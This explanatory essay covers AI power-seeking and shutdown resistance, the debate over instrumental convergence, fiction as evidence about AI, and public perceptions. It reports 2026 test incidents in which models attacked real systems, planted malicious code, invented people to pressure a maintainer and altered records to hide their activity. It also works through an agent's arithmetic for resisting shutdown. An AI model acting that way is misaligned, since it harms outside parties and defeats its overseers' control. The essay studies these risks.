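The argument begins with an agent that has a final goal and chooses whatever action is most likely to advance it. The goal must also require the agent to act in the future. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it reacts to the current temperature and doesn't plan.

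Staying in operation and having resources must also help with the agent's goal. For most goals they would, but an agent that wanted to be switched off would have no use for survival, and one with a trusted successor might not need to do the work itself.

The agent must also be able to understand this and act on it. Deep Blue chose moves to win at chess, but it could represent only positions on the board, and IBM could unplug it at any time.

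Finally, the agent must not value anything else enough to outweigh the advantage of power. An agent that also valued its operators' right to switch it off might let them, even though it would get less work done.

If all of this holds, the agent will tend to protect itself and collect resources. It will seek power over people only if they are in the way. They often would be, because they can switch it off and own most of the resources. Colossus faces this situation when its makers try to take its missiles away.

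### The shutdown problem in numbers

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit for each step of a job that lasts 100 steps. After step 10, there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off. It can give up 5 units to prevent this.

If the agent does nothing, it has 10 units when the shutdown might happen and an even chance of earning the other 90, so it expects 55. If it gives up 5 units to avoid the risk of shutdown, it will certainly finish the job and end up with 95. The agent earns no units for staying on, yet it would give up as many as 45 to avoid that risk.

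Now suppose its designers subtract 50 units whenever it resists. Resisting then leaves it with 45 units, so it does better by leaving the switch alone.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected units |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 + (0.5 × 90) | 55 |
| Pays to prevent shutdown | 100 − 5 | 95 |
| Pays, with a penalty for resisting | 100 − 5 − 50 | 45 |

Any penalty above 40 units would deter the agent from resisting here, but a penalty that is large enough for one job can be too small for another. If the job lasts 1,000 steps, the agent expects 505 units if it does nothing and 995 if it resists, so it would still resist with a 50-unit penalty. The penalty also has to be likely enough. If the designers would notice resistance only 70% of the time, a 50-unit penalty lowers the agent's expected total in the first job by only 35 units, and resisting is again the better choice.

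The designers also have to decide what counts as resistance. If the penalty covers only tampering with the switch, the agent might spend 20 units persuading its operators not to use it, and finish with 80.

Even without a penalty, the agent doesn't always resist shutdown. If the chance of shutdown were 5%, the agent would lose 4.5 units on average by accepting the risk and 5 by removing it, so resisting would be a waste. Resisting is also a waste if only a few steps of the job remain. Instrumental convergence therefore gives agents a reason to resist, but its strength depends on the job.

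### Are we projecting ourselves onto machines?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case against expecting machines to seek power in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain social status and have children. But Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't create the drive any more than horns do.

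Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They argue that AI had no need to develop a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals we give it. They worry much more about AI weapons and lost jobs than about machines seeking power.

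The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues, in a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He has also observed that few technology prophets imagine an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he calls the imagined disaster the "Robopocalypse" and says people commonly illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* films.

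These arguments work well against Lore and Radius, whose motives are those of a proud or resentful human, but less well against Asimov's Machines. In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun by disputing the premise that a machine will protect itself only if evolution or a designer has given it a survival instinct. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off before it succeeds, but it can press a button to disable that person. As Russell writes in his book *Human Compatible*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot's best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred and no survival instinct.

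LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. He said designers could add a term to its objective that forbids harming people, and correct the objective when they noticed a problem. He also argued that the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. Both answers are sound within limits. The safeguard is the 50-unit penalty, and a short errand leaves few steps to protect. LeCun and Russell largely agree about what follows from the robot's goal, but they disagree about whether designers will get the safeguards right before a mistake becomes too serious to correct.

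Russell prefers to make the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose the agent's remaining 90 steps are equally likely to all do good, worth 1 unit each, or all do harm, worth minus 1 each. Its operators can tell which, and will switch it off only if it is doing harm. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 55 units, but blocking it is worth only 5, because the possible good and harm cancel out and blocking uses up 5 units. The agent therefore has a reason of its own to leave the switch working. This depends on the operators knowing better than the agent, and on the agent believing that they do.

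LeCun and Zador's point about evolution may also be weaker than it seems. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it and then begins to question it. Developers do select among AI systems, since they keep and build on the ones that perform well. Selection by people can make things tamer, as it did with dogs, but it can also favour a machine that gets results in ways its makers wouldn't have chosen.

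In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also argues that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions, because working that out is part of intelligence. But an AI could understand what people want without wanting it too. Pinker says that goals are separate from intelligence, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If he is right, great intelligence would not by itself make a machine want to dominate us or share our aims.

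The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the projection comes from modern companies rather than our primate past. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that the AI pursues growth at any cost and never considers whether this is a good idea, which most adults can do. He thought technology executives found such an AI easy to believe in because they ran companies that behaved the same way.

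Chiang explains well why the story appeals to executives, but a prediction made for embarrassing reasons can still be right. The companies he was criticising are also the ones building AI. If they reward a machine for one measurable result, it might well become as single-minded as he describes.

Another objection is that today's AI doesn't have the right kind of goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry suggests that the word "goal" misleads us because we use it for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist from one situation to the next, along with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, while programs have narrow targets that depend on the context. This challenges the starting premise of the instrumental argument, since an agent with no lasting aim has little reason to protect its future.

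Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) starts with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which the AI model GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it by pretending to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls the story wildly misleading because human researchers had guided the model. She then asks the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo what it would take for an AI to care about its survival.

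Di Paolo says that a machine would need something like a living body to want anything. A cell must keep taking in matter and energy or it will fall apart, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it doesn't. Such a robot might ask whether a task could wait until tomorrow. It would care about its own existence before your goals, so Gefter concludes that self-preservation can't be a mere subgoal.

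The agent with the 100-step job doesn't care about existing, but it still benefits from blocking the switch. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but an operator who wants to stop the agent has the same problem either way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Gefter also interviews, acknowledges a similar risk. She says that an AI with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

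### What AI models did in 2026

Gefter became convinced that there was no reason to fear AI would trick people in order to survive and take over, unless somebody told it to. A few months later, AI models attacked and tricked real people without anyone telling them to, though not in order to survive.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed.

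Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless because they kept trying to solve the exercise even when doing so could cause harm. They also tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the exercise. One unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. This may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

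In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It later admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When researchers changed the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

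A separate case did involve deception. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave several models internet access during a similar exercise, with some of their safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code.

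Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model had earlier ruled out one kind of attack because it would cause real-world harm. It later wrote that the consequences were real, but carried on. When someone questioned the code, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and the AI Security Institute found no evidence of harm. The institute told Liu and Gold (2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*) that it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person.

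The institute's researchers then recreated the episode in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

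Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it was more likely to suspect that its conduct was being tested. These results are a problem for Pinker's argument that intelligence includes understanding what people want, because the models could judge correctly that the attack was wrong and often attacked anyway.

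None of these models behaved much like Radius or Lore. The investigators describe no grievance against humans, contempt for them or effort to stay switched on. HAL's remark about the importance of the mission and the Borg's habit of treating people as a means to something else are closer matches. Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer as a possible way to finish the exercise.

The security expert Bruce Schneier compared such behaviour to a genie's, which grants a wish in a way nobody expected. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes him and mentions media reports of a case in Australia, where an AI agent was asked to reserve a place in an early morning gym class. The agent hacked into the gym's system and removed another customer's reservation. A folk-tale genie is a better model than Skynet in that it need not want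 power for itself.

The incidents only partly support instrumental convergence. The models looked for money, accounts and access that nobody had told them to get, because these would help with the task. But they didn't collect resources for later use or try to prevent a shutdown. Boudry's description of narrow, context-dependent goals fits them well. His distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because a narrow goal was enough to make a model attack strangers.

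Most of the evidence also comes from unusual conditions, in which models without the safeguards of released products took tests that called for hacking. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In its simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The bias in the models' reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning", has no obvious counterpart among the fictional motives. Mythos 5 kept finding bad reasons to think that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers did not find it using equally bad reasons to conclude that the maintainer was real. They suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the bias didn't become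 more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

Whatever its cause, this kind of reasoning could defeat the safeguard LeCun proposed. Suppose the agent with the 100-step job expects its 50-unit penalty only if its operators are real, and has convinced itself that there is a 90% chance they are simulated. Its expected penalty then falls to 5 units, so preventing the shutdown is worth 90 units and leaving the switch alone is worth only 55. The agent therefore resists. Correcting its beliefs would fix that agent, but might not have fixed Mythos 5, which often attacked even when it could say that the attack would harm a real person.

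## What a story can and cannot show about real AI

HAL resembles Mythos 5 in some ways, but nobody could have learned from *2001* how Mythos 5 would behave. The comparison depends on records of what the model did. For decades no such records existed, and people who wondered what a dangerous AI would be like had arguments, experiments on much weaker systems and many stories. Anyone who treats the events of a story as if someone had observed them is relying on fictional evidence.

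### Why a plot is not an observation

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the best-known argument against treating fiction as evidence. Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a talk four years earlier, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461). More than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first asked if he meant something like *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them thought the films were true, but he believed the films shaped their reasoning anyway.

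Fiction writers have to entertain, which is different from forecasting. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes drive off an army of robots, but few people would enjoy watching it.

A careful viewer could try to correct for this by assuming that real life has fewer heroes. Yudkowsky thinks such corrections don't go far enough, because an author has to choose every event and detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%. Readers then remember the author's hundreds of choices under a single label such as "*The Matrix*".

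The label makes one very specific future seem like a natural starting point. Yudkowsky explains the problem by measuring evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Suppose it takes 100 bits to pick out the world of *The Matrix* from all possible futures. Someone with 98 bits has narrowed the possibilities to four. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has narrowed them just as far without any of that evidence.

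Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or like *A.I.*, in which a robot boy longs for his mother's love. One reader suggested answering "No." Arguing for either film means accepting that the future will resemble one of them.

The nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, dated 29 August 1997, never happened. Yudkowsky argues that people cite it as if it had happened on another planet much like ours. He once caught himself making the same kind of mistake. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced equipment but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating a fictional character's experience as evidence about technology.

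He thinks the Borg mislead people in a similar way. Someone who has seen three zebras expects the next one to be like them. Viewers who have seen three Borg hear about a brain implant and picture cold people in black who walk heavily. They don't ask how anyone could know that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less kind.

### The numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be hostile. Suppose also that 90% of AI stories would feature a hostile machine whether or not real AI were going to be hostile, because hostile machines make good villains. If the reader then finds a hostile machine in a story, their estimate should stay at 10%.

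Suppose there are 1,000 such readers, each in a different possible world, and AI will be hostile in 100 of those worlds. In those 100 worlds, 90 readers find a hostile machine in their story, as do 810 of the 900 readers in the other worlds. Of the 900 readers whose stories include a hostile machine, 90, or 10%, live in a world where AI will be hostile. That is also the share among all 1,000 readers, so the story should not change the estimate.

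The result changes if readers think that stories depend on the facts.

| What the reader assumes about stories | Hostile stories if AI will be hostile | Hostile stories if it won't | Estimate after one hostile story | Estimate after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers want a good villain either way | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Writers have a little foresight | 90% | 80% | 11% | 12% |
| Stories are like news reports | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

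Few people would defend the assumption in the bottom row, but anyone who cites *The Terminator* as a precedent reasons as if it were true. The middle row is more reasonable. Each story has only a small effect there, but ten hostile stories would raise that reader's estimate to about 27% if the writers had reached their plots independently.

Storytellers rarely come up with their ideas about AI independently. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on workshops with more than 150 experts, quotes Lana Wachowski, a director of *The Matrix*, on how studios approve films by looking at past ones. Ten imitations of *The Terminator* are therefore little better as evidence about real AI than the original alone. The workshops also found that people in Britain most often picture an intelligent machine as the Terminator, while people in Japan picture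 Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Both countries face the same technology, so most of the difference must come from the stories they tell.

The same reasoning applies to reassuring stories, so watching Data shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the danger from AI. A warning also isn't less likely to be true because it sounds like a film. If Hollywood would have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was dangerous, the film can't show that the danger is imaginary. Eden found that critics of AI risk often attack film plots instead of the scientific hypotheses, and that some have attributed those plots to researchers who had distanced themselves from them.

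### How the Borg got their motives

Much of a fictional machine's motive can come from causes that have nothing to do with machines, as the production history of the Borg shows. Maurice Hurley wanted insects because he thought an insect mentality was relentless. In his original idea, the Borg were indifferent to people. He said in a 1990 magazine interview, quoted by Memory Alpha, that they had "no mercy, no feelings toward you", only their own agenda, and wouldn't care if all of them died carrying it out.

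Hurley had planned to introduce the Borg at the end of the first season, in a two-part story that would unite the Federation and its Romulan rivals against a common enemy. According to CBR's *TV Legends*, the 1988 writers' strike forced him to finish the script in a hurry, and the Borg had to wait until the following season. The writers also dropped a planned connection with the parasites that had taken over Starfleet officers in an earlier episode. Insects would have cost too much, and the designers tried a reptilian look before settling on cyborgs. TrekCore reports that the cyborg costumes still put "Q Who" $50,000 over budget.

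An insect swarm's attacks need no explanation, but once the villains were half machine, viewers could wonder why living beings would do that to themselves. In Forgotten Trek's *Creating the Borg*, costume designer Durinda Rice Wood recalls that the producers asked for something cold and automaton-like, without emotions. She imagined that the Borg replaced body parts as they wore out, much as an old person gets a new hip, and she wanted each drone to have different machinery because people wear out differently. The scriptwriters later gave the Borg a different motive, the pursuit of perfection.

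Begeek's *Pourquoi le premier plan des Borg aurait affaibli Star Trek* (2026) argues that the forced change from insects to cyborgs improved the Borg. In its view, insects would have remained an enemy that attacks from outside, whereas the cyborgs absorb their victims, and without that the stories of Picard and Seven of Nine would have been impossible. This goes too far, because the parasites had already taken over people without implants, so Hurley's insects could have done something similar. The Borg also assimilated no one in their first episode, although they were already cyborgs. The cyborg bodies suited the new motive of assimilation, but the writers still had to choose that motive.

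The Borg Queen changed the Borg's motive again. Ronald D. Moore, who co-wrote *First Contact*, says in SlashFilm's *Creating Star Trek's Borg Queen Was A Unique Challenge Behind The Scenes* that the writers argued over her at length. She was "antithetical to the idea of the Borg", but a collective voice left the other characters with no individual to deal with. In SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Writers Didn't Invent The Borg Queen*, his co-writer Brannon Braga says the idea began when the head of Paramount, who he thinks was Jonathan Dolgen, complained that the Borg were boring zombies and needed a voice. The writers thought of a beehive and added a queen.

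Neither account describes the writers asking how a group mind would actually behave, and they didn't follow the beehive closely either. A queen bee lays eggs but doesn't command the workers, whereas the Borg Queen gives her drones a common direction and has a person's wishes, such as wanting Picard to come to her willingly. SlashFilm's critic thinks this made the Borg less threatening, because they now had a leader whom someone could bargain with or trick. The indifferent Borg that Hurley had started with were hard to write scenes for, so the writers gave them a character with feelings.

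In a 2025 essay for Reactor, the historian Surekha Davies compares the Borg to companies that train AI on creative work without permission. She warns that regularly consuming machine-made fakes could turn people into drones whose minds are controlled by whoever programs the system. One of her readers objected that the Borg represent fears of AI only by accident. That would matter only if Davies offered the Borg as a reason to expect that future, rather than as a way to describe something she has observed independently, because an accidental resemblance gives no grounds for expecting the rest of the story to come true.

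### What a story can do instead

Wei Dai, who writes on the same forum as Yudkowsky, replied to him in 2010 with *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, which argues that fiction can provide insight even when it provides little evidence. Insight here mostly means thinking of a possibility that deserved some weight all along. A mind that could instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows wouldn't need such insight, but people overlook possibilities all the time. Someone who has never imagined a machine that pursues its goal without anger can't give that possibility any weight.

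One of Dai's readers first got the idea of an efficient, goal-seeking agent from the T-1000, the shape-shifting killer in *Terminator 2*. The reader also pointed out that a real T-1000 would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear view, and that Skynet could have sent a bomb instead. The reader kept the concept but rejected the plot, which works only because the film's T-1000 is less efficient than such an agent would be.

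A story can also refute a claim that something is impossible by describing a coherent example of it. Asimov's Machines, for instance, protect themselves only for humanity's sake. If the reader can't find a contradiction in them, they disprove the general rule that a machine would protect itself only if it feared death, even though they are fictional.

Stories can also expose assumptions people didn't know they were making. A viewer who is surprised when Data takes aim in "The Most Toys" may have assumed, like Fajo, that only an angry android would shoot.

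Philosophers use thought experiments for these purposes. Searle's Chinese Room is imaginary, but nobody objects to it for that reason. The argument depends only on the answers being good and the person inside not understanding Chinese, so changing the size of the room wouldn't affect it.

A story has to meet similar conditions. The machine's goal and abilities must stay the same from scene to scene, unless something in the story changes them. The characters must know only what people in their position would know. The outcome must follow from the machine's goal and abilities and the characters' knowledge, not from a coincidence the author needed. Asimov's story meets these conditions well, because Calvin can explain each of the Machines' small errors by the rule they follow.

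The Borg are a poor model of what AI might want because a viewer can't predict what the Collective would do next without knowing which writers were in charge. In 1990 the Borg take Picard because they want a single voice to speak for them. In *First Contact* the Queen says she was there at the time, and Memory Alpha points out that this seems to remove their reason for taking him.

Another of Dai's readers thought that in a sane world people would learn about the future from serious analysis instead. This reader saw *The Terminator* as fiction and the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal leads it to turn everything it can reach into paperclips, as analysis. But the paperclip maximizer is also a story, though a very short one. It is more useful for analysis because, beyond a goal and great ability, it contains almost no details that a reader could mistake for a prediction.

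People can also learn from fiction without getting new ideas from it. The essay *Learning from counterfactuals* describes how its author's reactions to fictional catastrophes inform real decisions. Those reactions really happened, so they are evidence, but only about the reader. Similarly, *The Terminator* is good evidence of what a studio in 1984 thought people would pay to see.

### Three claims about dangerous machines

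Storytelling favours conflict, as the Royal Society observes, and would produce hostile machines whatever real ones were like, so the number of them on screen doesn't support the common expectation that a dangerous machine would be openly hostile. Ash and Ava show that a machine could be both dangerous and pleasant company, but not how often that would happen. In a real case, Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, which is much better evidence that a dangerous machine may hide what it is doing.

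Stories are even weaker evidence that humans will notice the change in time. Bostrom couldn't remember seeing a film in which nobody notices anything until everyone is dead. Writers need characters who notice, so we can't infer our own chances from the characters' success.

Soong's hidden recall command in "Brothers" is still enough to refute the claim that careful observers would always get a warning, but it doesn't show how often they would. The crew's survival doesn't follow from the premise in the same way, because the writers needed the characters for later episodes. The record with real models is mixed. A maintainer caught Mythos 5's malicious code in the British test, but outside systems installed its package in the other incident.

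Fiction can better support the claim that an indifferent machine can be as dangerous as a hateful one, because that claim is partly about what is possible. In "Q Who", the Borg cut a piece out of the *Enterprise* with eighteen people inside, apparently without caring about them either way. If the Borg had hated those people, but had the same power and the same interest in the ship, the eighteen would have been no worse off.

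Indifference is as dangerous as hatred only for people who are in the way or who have something the machine can use. The drones in that episode walk past the rest of the crew, whom a hateful enemy would have attacked. A machine that wants one piece of a ship may endanger a few people, but one that wants unlimited resources could endanger everyone. Judging whether anyone will build such a machine requires the arguments about instrumental goals and tests of real systems.

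### The trouble with the Terminator

People who campaign about AI risk often complain about the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats such as nuclear weapons and AI. She says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She thinks the image makes people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", though real AI systems are not malevolent. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets use the Terminator to illustrate AI safety, and it blames tight deadlines and the need for familiar, sensational pictures. Eden adds that articles illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face tend to simplify the subject and often mock it.

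Matthew Yglesias disagrees with the campaigners. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he argues that *Terminator* is a good way to start a discussion of AI risk because people like to talk about films they enjoy. He says that the problem of aligning an AI with human aims plays a major role in the first film, though he concedes that most people remember the fights. Both sides have a point. The plot Yglesias defends includes a version of the shutdown problem, since Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, but the picture the campaigners object to, a photograph of a metal skeleton with a gun, doesn't convey that.

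The Royal Society suggests that researchers could draw people in with well-known stories, explain what is implausible about them, and then describe the real technology. Yudkowsky would advise against this, which he compares to a gun control debate where one side lets its opponents introduce it as "shooting freaks". Someone who starts by refuting *The Terminator* has already accepted a conversation about robot armies and who would win. His advice may suit a lecture, where the speaker chooses the opening, better than an interview where the journalist has already mentioned the film.

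Others want new stories. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb asks whether there is an "AI story crisis". The Future of Life Institute has run a competition in which teams imagine worlds with friendly AI. In one, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and another has digital nations without borders. The institute has also joined with Hollywood, Health & Society, which works with screenwriters, to give prizes for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Javorsky argues that people can't reduce risks or work towards a good future without first imagining them, an argument close to Dai's case for insight.

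The people calling for new stories have different aims, and these can conflict. Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wants fiction that considers machines "for what they are". Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab asks why science fiction can't give us hope. A story about an indifferent machine that nobody notices in time might be more accurate than *The Terminator* but much less hopeful.

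A contest for hopeful scripts selects its plots, just as a studio does. If 90% of the entries feature a kindly AI because the rules ask for one, they are no better as evidence about real AI than the stories of hostile machines they are meant to replace. They could still supply ideas, provided that readers don't take them for forecasts. The Royal Society thinks that trying to control what stories the public hears is "neither achievable nor desirable", and prefers a wider range of stories and authors.

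It is also doubtful that audiences would watch stories written to instruct. The Royal Society notes that utopias are notoriously hard to make engaging, because a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. It sees some hope, though, since one unconventional hit can persuade studios to pay for others like it. The winning script in the first television contest takes place in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, but the story still includes a murder.

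## Whether science fiction changes what the public believes about AI

People who call for new stories about AI assume that the old ones have changed the public's mind. That assumption combines three claims. There is good evidence for the first, that people know AI through fiction, which researchers can check by asking what comes to mind when people hear the term. The evidence is mixed for the second, that people who watch a lot of science fiction hold different views from people who watch little. There is very little evidence for the third and strongest claim, that watching causes the difference. Testing it properly means randomly assigning what people watch.

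### The pictures people already have

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, excluding anyone who studied science or technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024 and 2025. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and said separately what they expected.

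The students easily imagined bad futures. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film this way, as shorthand they expected the interviewer to understand. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and vague, or resembled the present with better household technology, such as houses that obey spoken commands and robots that wash the dishes. Only a few students drew on fiction to describe good futures, mentioning *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

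People can picture a disaster without expecting one. Only two of the 60 students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed that films exaggerate real problems, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' negativity and came to think better of AI.

Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories. That is plausible, but disasters may be easier to describe than happiness, whatever the subject. Most people could probably describe a terrible holiday in more detail than a pleasant one. Interviews about a technology that has inspired few disaster films would help distinguish between these explanations.

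The study also suggests that fiction reaches people who avoid it. Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students thought fiction had not influenced them at all, but seven of them mentioned it. A mention doesn't prove influence, however, because people can bring up *The Matrix* to disagree with it.

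Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI, 40% named films or television shows, compared with 45% for social media and 42% for television reports. Only 13% said they had learned about it by using products that contained it. One American respondent asked whether people had stopped watching films, since AI in science fiction "ALWAYS ends badly".

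How often people mention fiction depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey in which a representative sample of 1,936 American adults gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, while nearly half gave a general answer about technology, such as "robots" or "computers".

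Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Only 14 of the 622 who answered (about 2%) mentioned fiction, although a quarter mentioned robots. People asked to explain something try to define it rather than name a film, as they could if asked for their first thought. The Hungarian students had at least half an hour to mention a film.

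Some people's answers to questions about AI probably draw on films without naming any. In a thesis on how the media present AI, Obozintsev concluded from people's written answers that killer robots in popular entertainment give them a foundation for understanding AI. But people can also recognise that foundation as fantasy. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of attitudes to AI in medicine, quotes a member of the public who had probably first encountered AI in "movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger" and thought of it as part of a fantasy world.

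### Eight stories that Britons had heard

In a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population, Cave and colleagues also tested how familiar particular stories about AI are. Those who had heard of AI read four hopeful and four fearful statements about what it might do. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

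| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than humans | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
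| Make people prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The idea behind Skynet and Colossus, that computers will become more powerful than humans, was well known to the people surveyed and worried many of them. The loss of jobs and human contact was better known and worried slightly more of them, though few famous films are about it. This doesn't fit well with the view that fear of AI comes mainly from films. But the survey can't settle the question, because it didn't separate ideas people had met in fiction from ideas they had met in the news.

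Even some of the hopes for AI caused widespread worry. Many more people were concerned than excited by the prospect of AI as a perfect friend. Fictional robots have often been good company, but judging by the figures, that probably hasn't made the public eager for such a friend.

### What heavy viewers should believe

Most research on whether science fiction changes what viewers believe draws on cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Television programmes repeat certain patterns. Crime, for example, is far more common on television than in most people's lives. People who watch for many hours a day see these patterns so often that examples come to mind easily when they judge how the world works. The theory therefore predicts that heavy viewers will come to see the world as television shows it. The predicted effect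 builds up over years, so the theory doesn't predict that a single film will change anyone's mind.

Researchers test the theory by comparing heavy and light viewers of similar age, education, politics and so on. The original version covered television as a whole, but later versions treat genres separately because hospital dramas and space adventures show viewers different patterns.

The theory makes a clear prediction about AI only if science fiction has a clear message about AI. Hostile machines seem to outnumber friendly ones, but Brewer and colleagues point out that the studies behind this impression had not counted portrayals systematically. Without such a count, the theory could explain either fear or enthusiasm among viewers, because researchers could attribute fear to the hostile machines and enthusiasm to the friendly ones.

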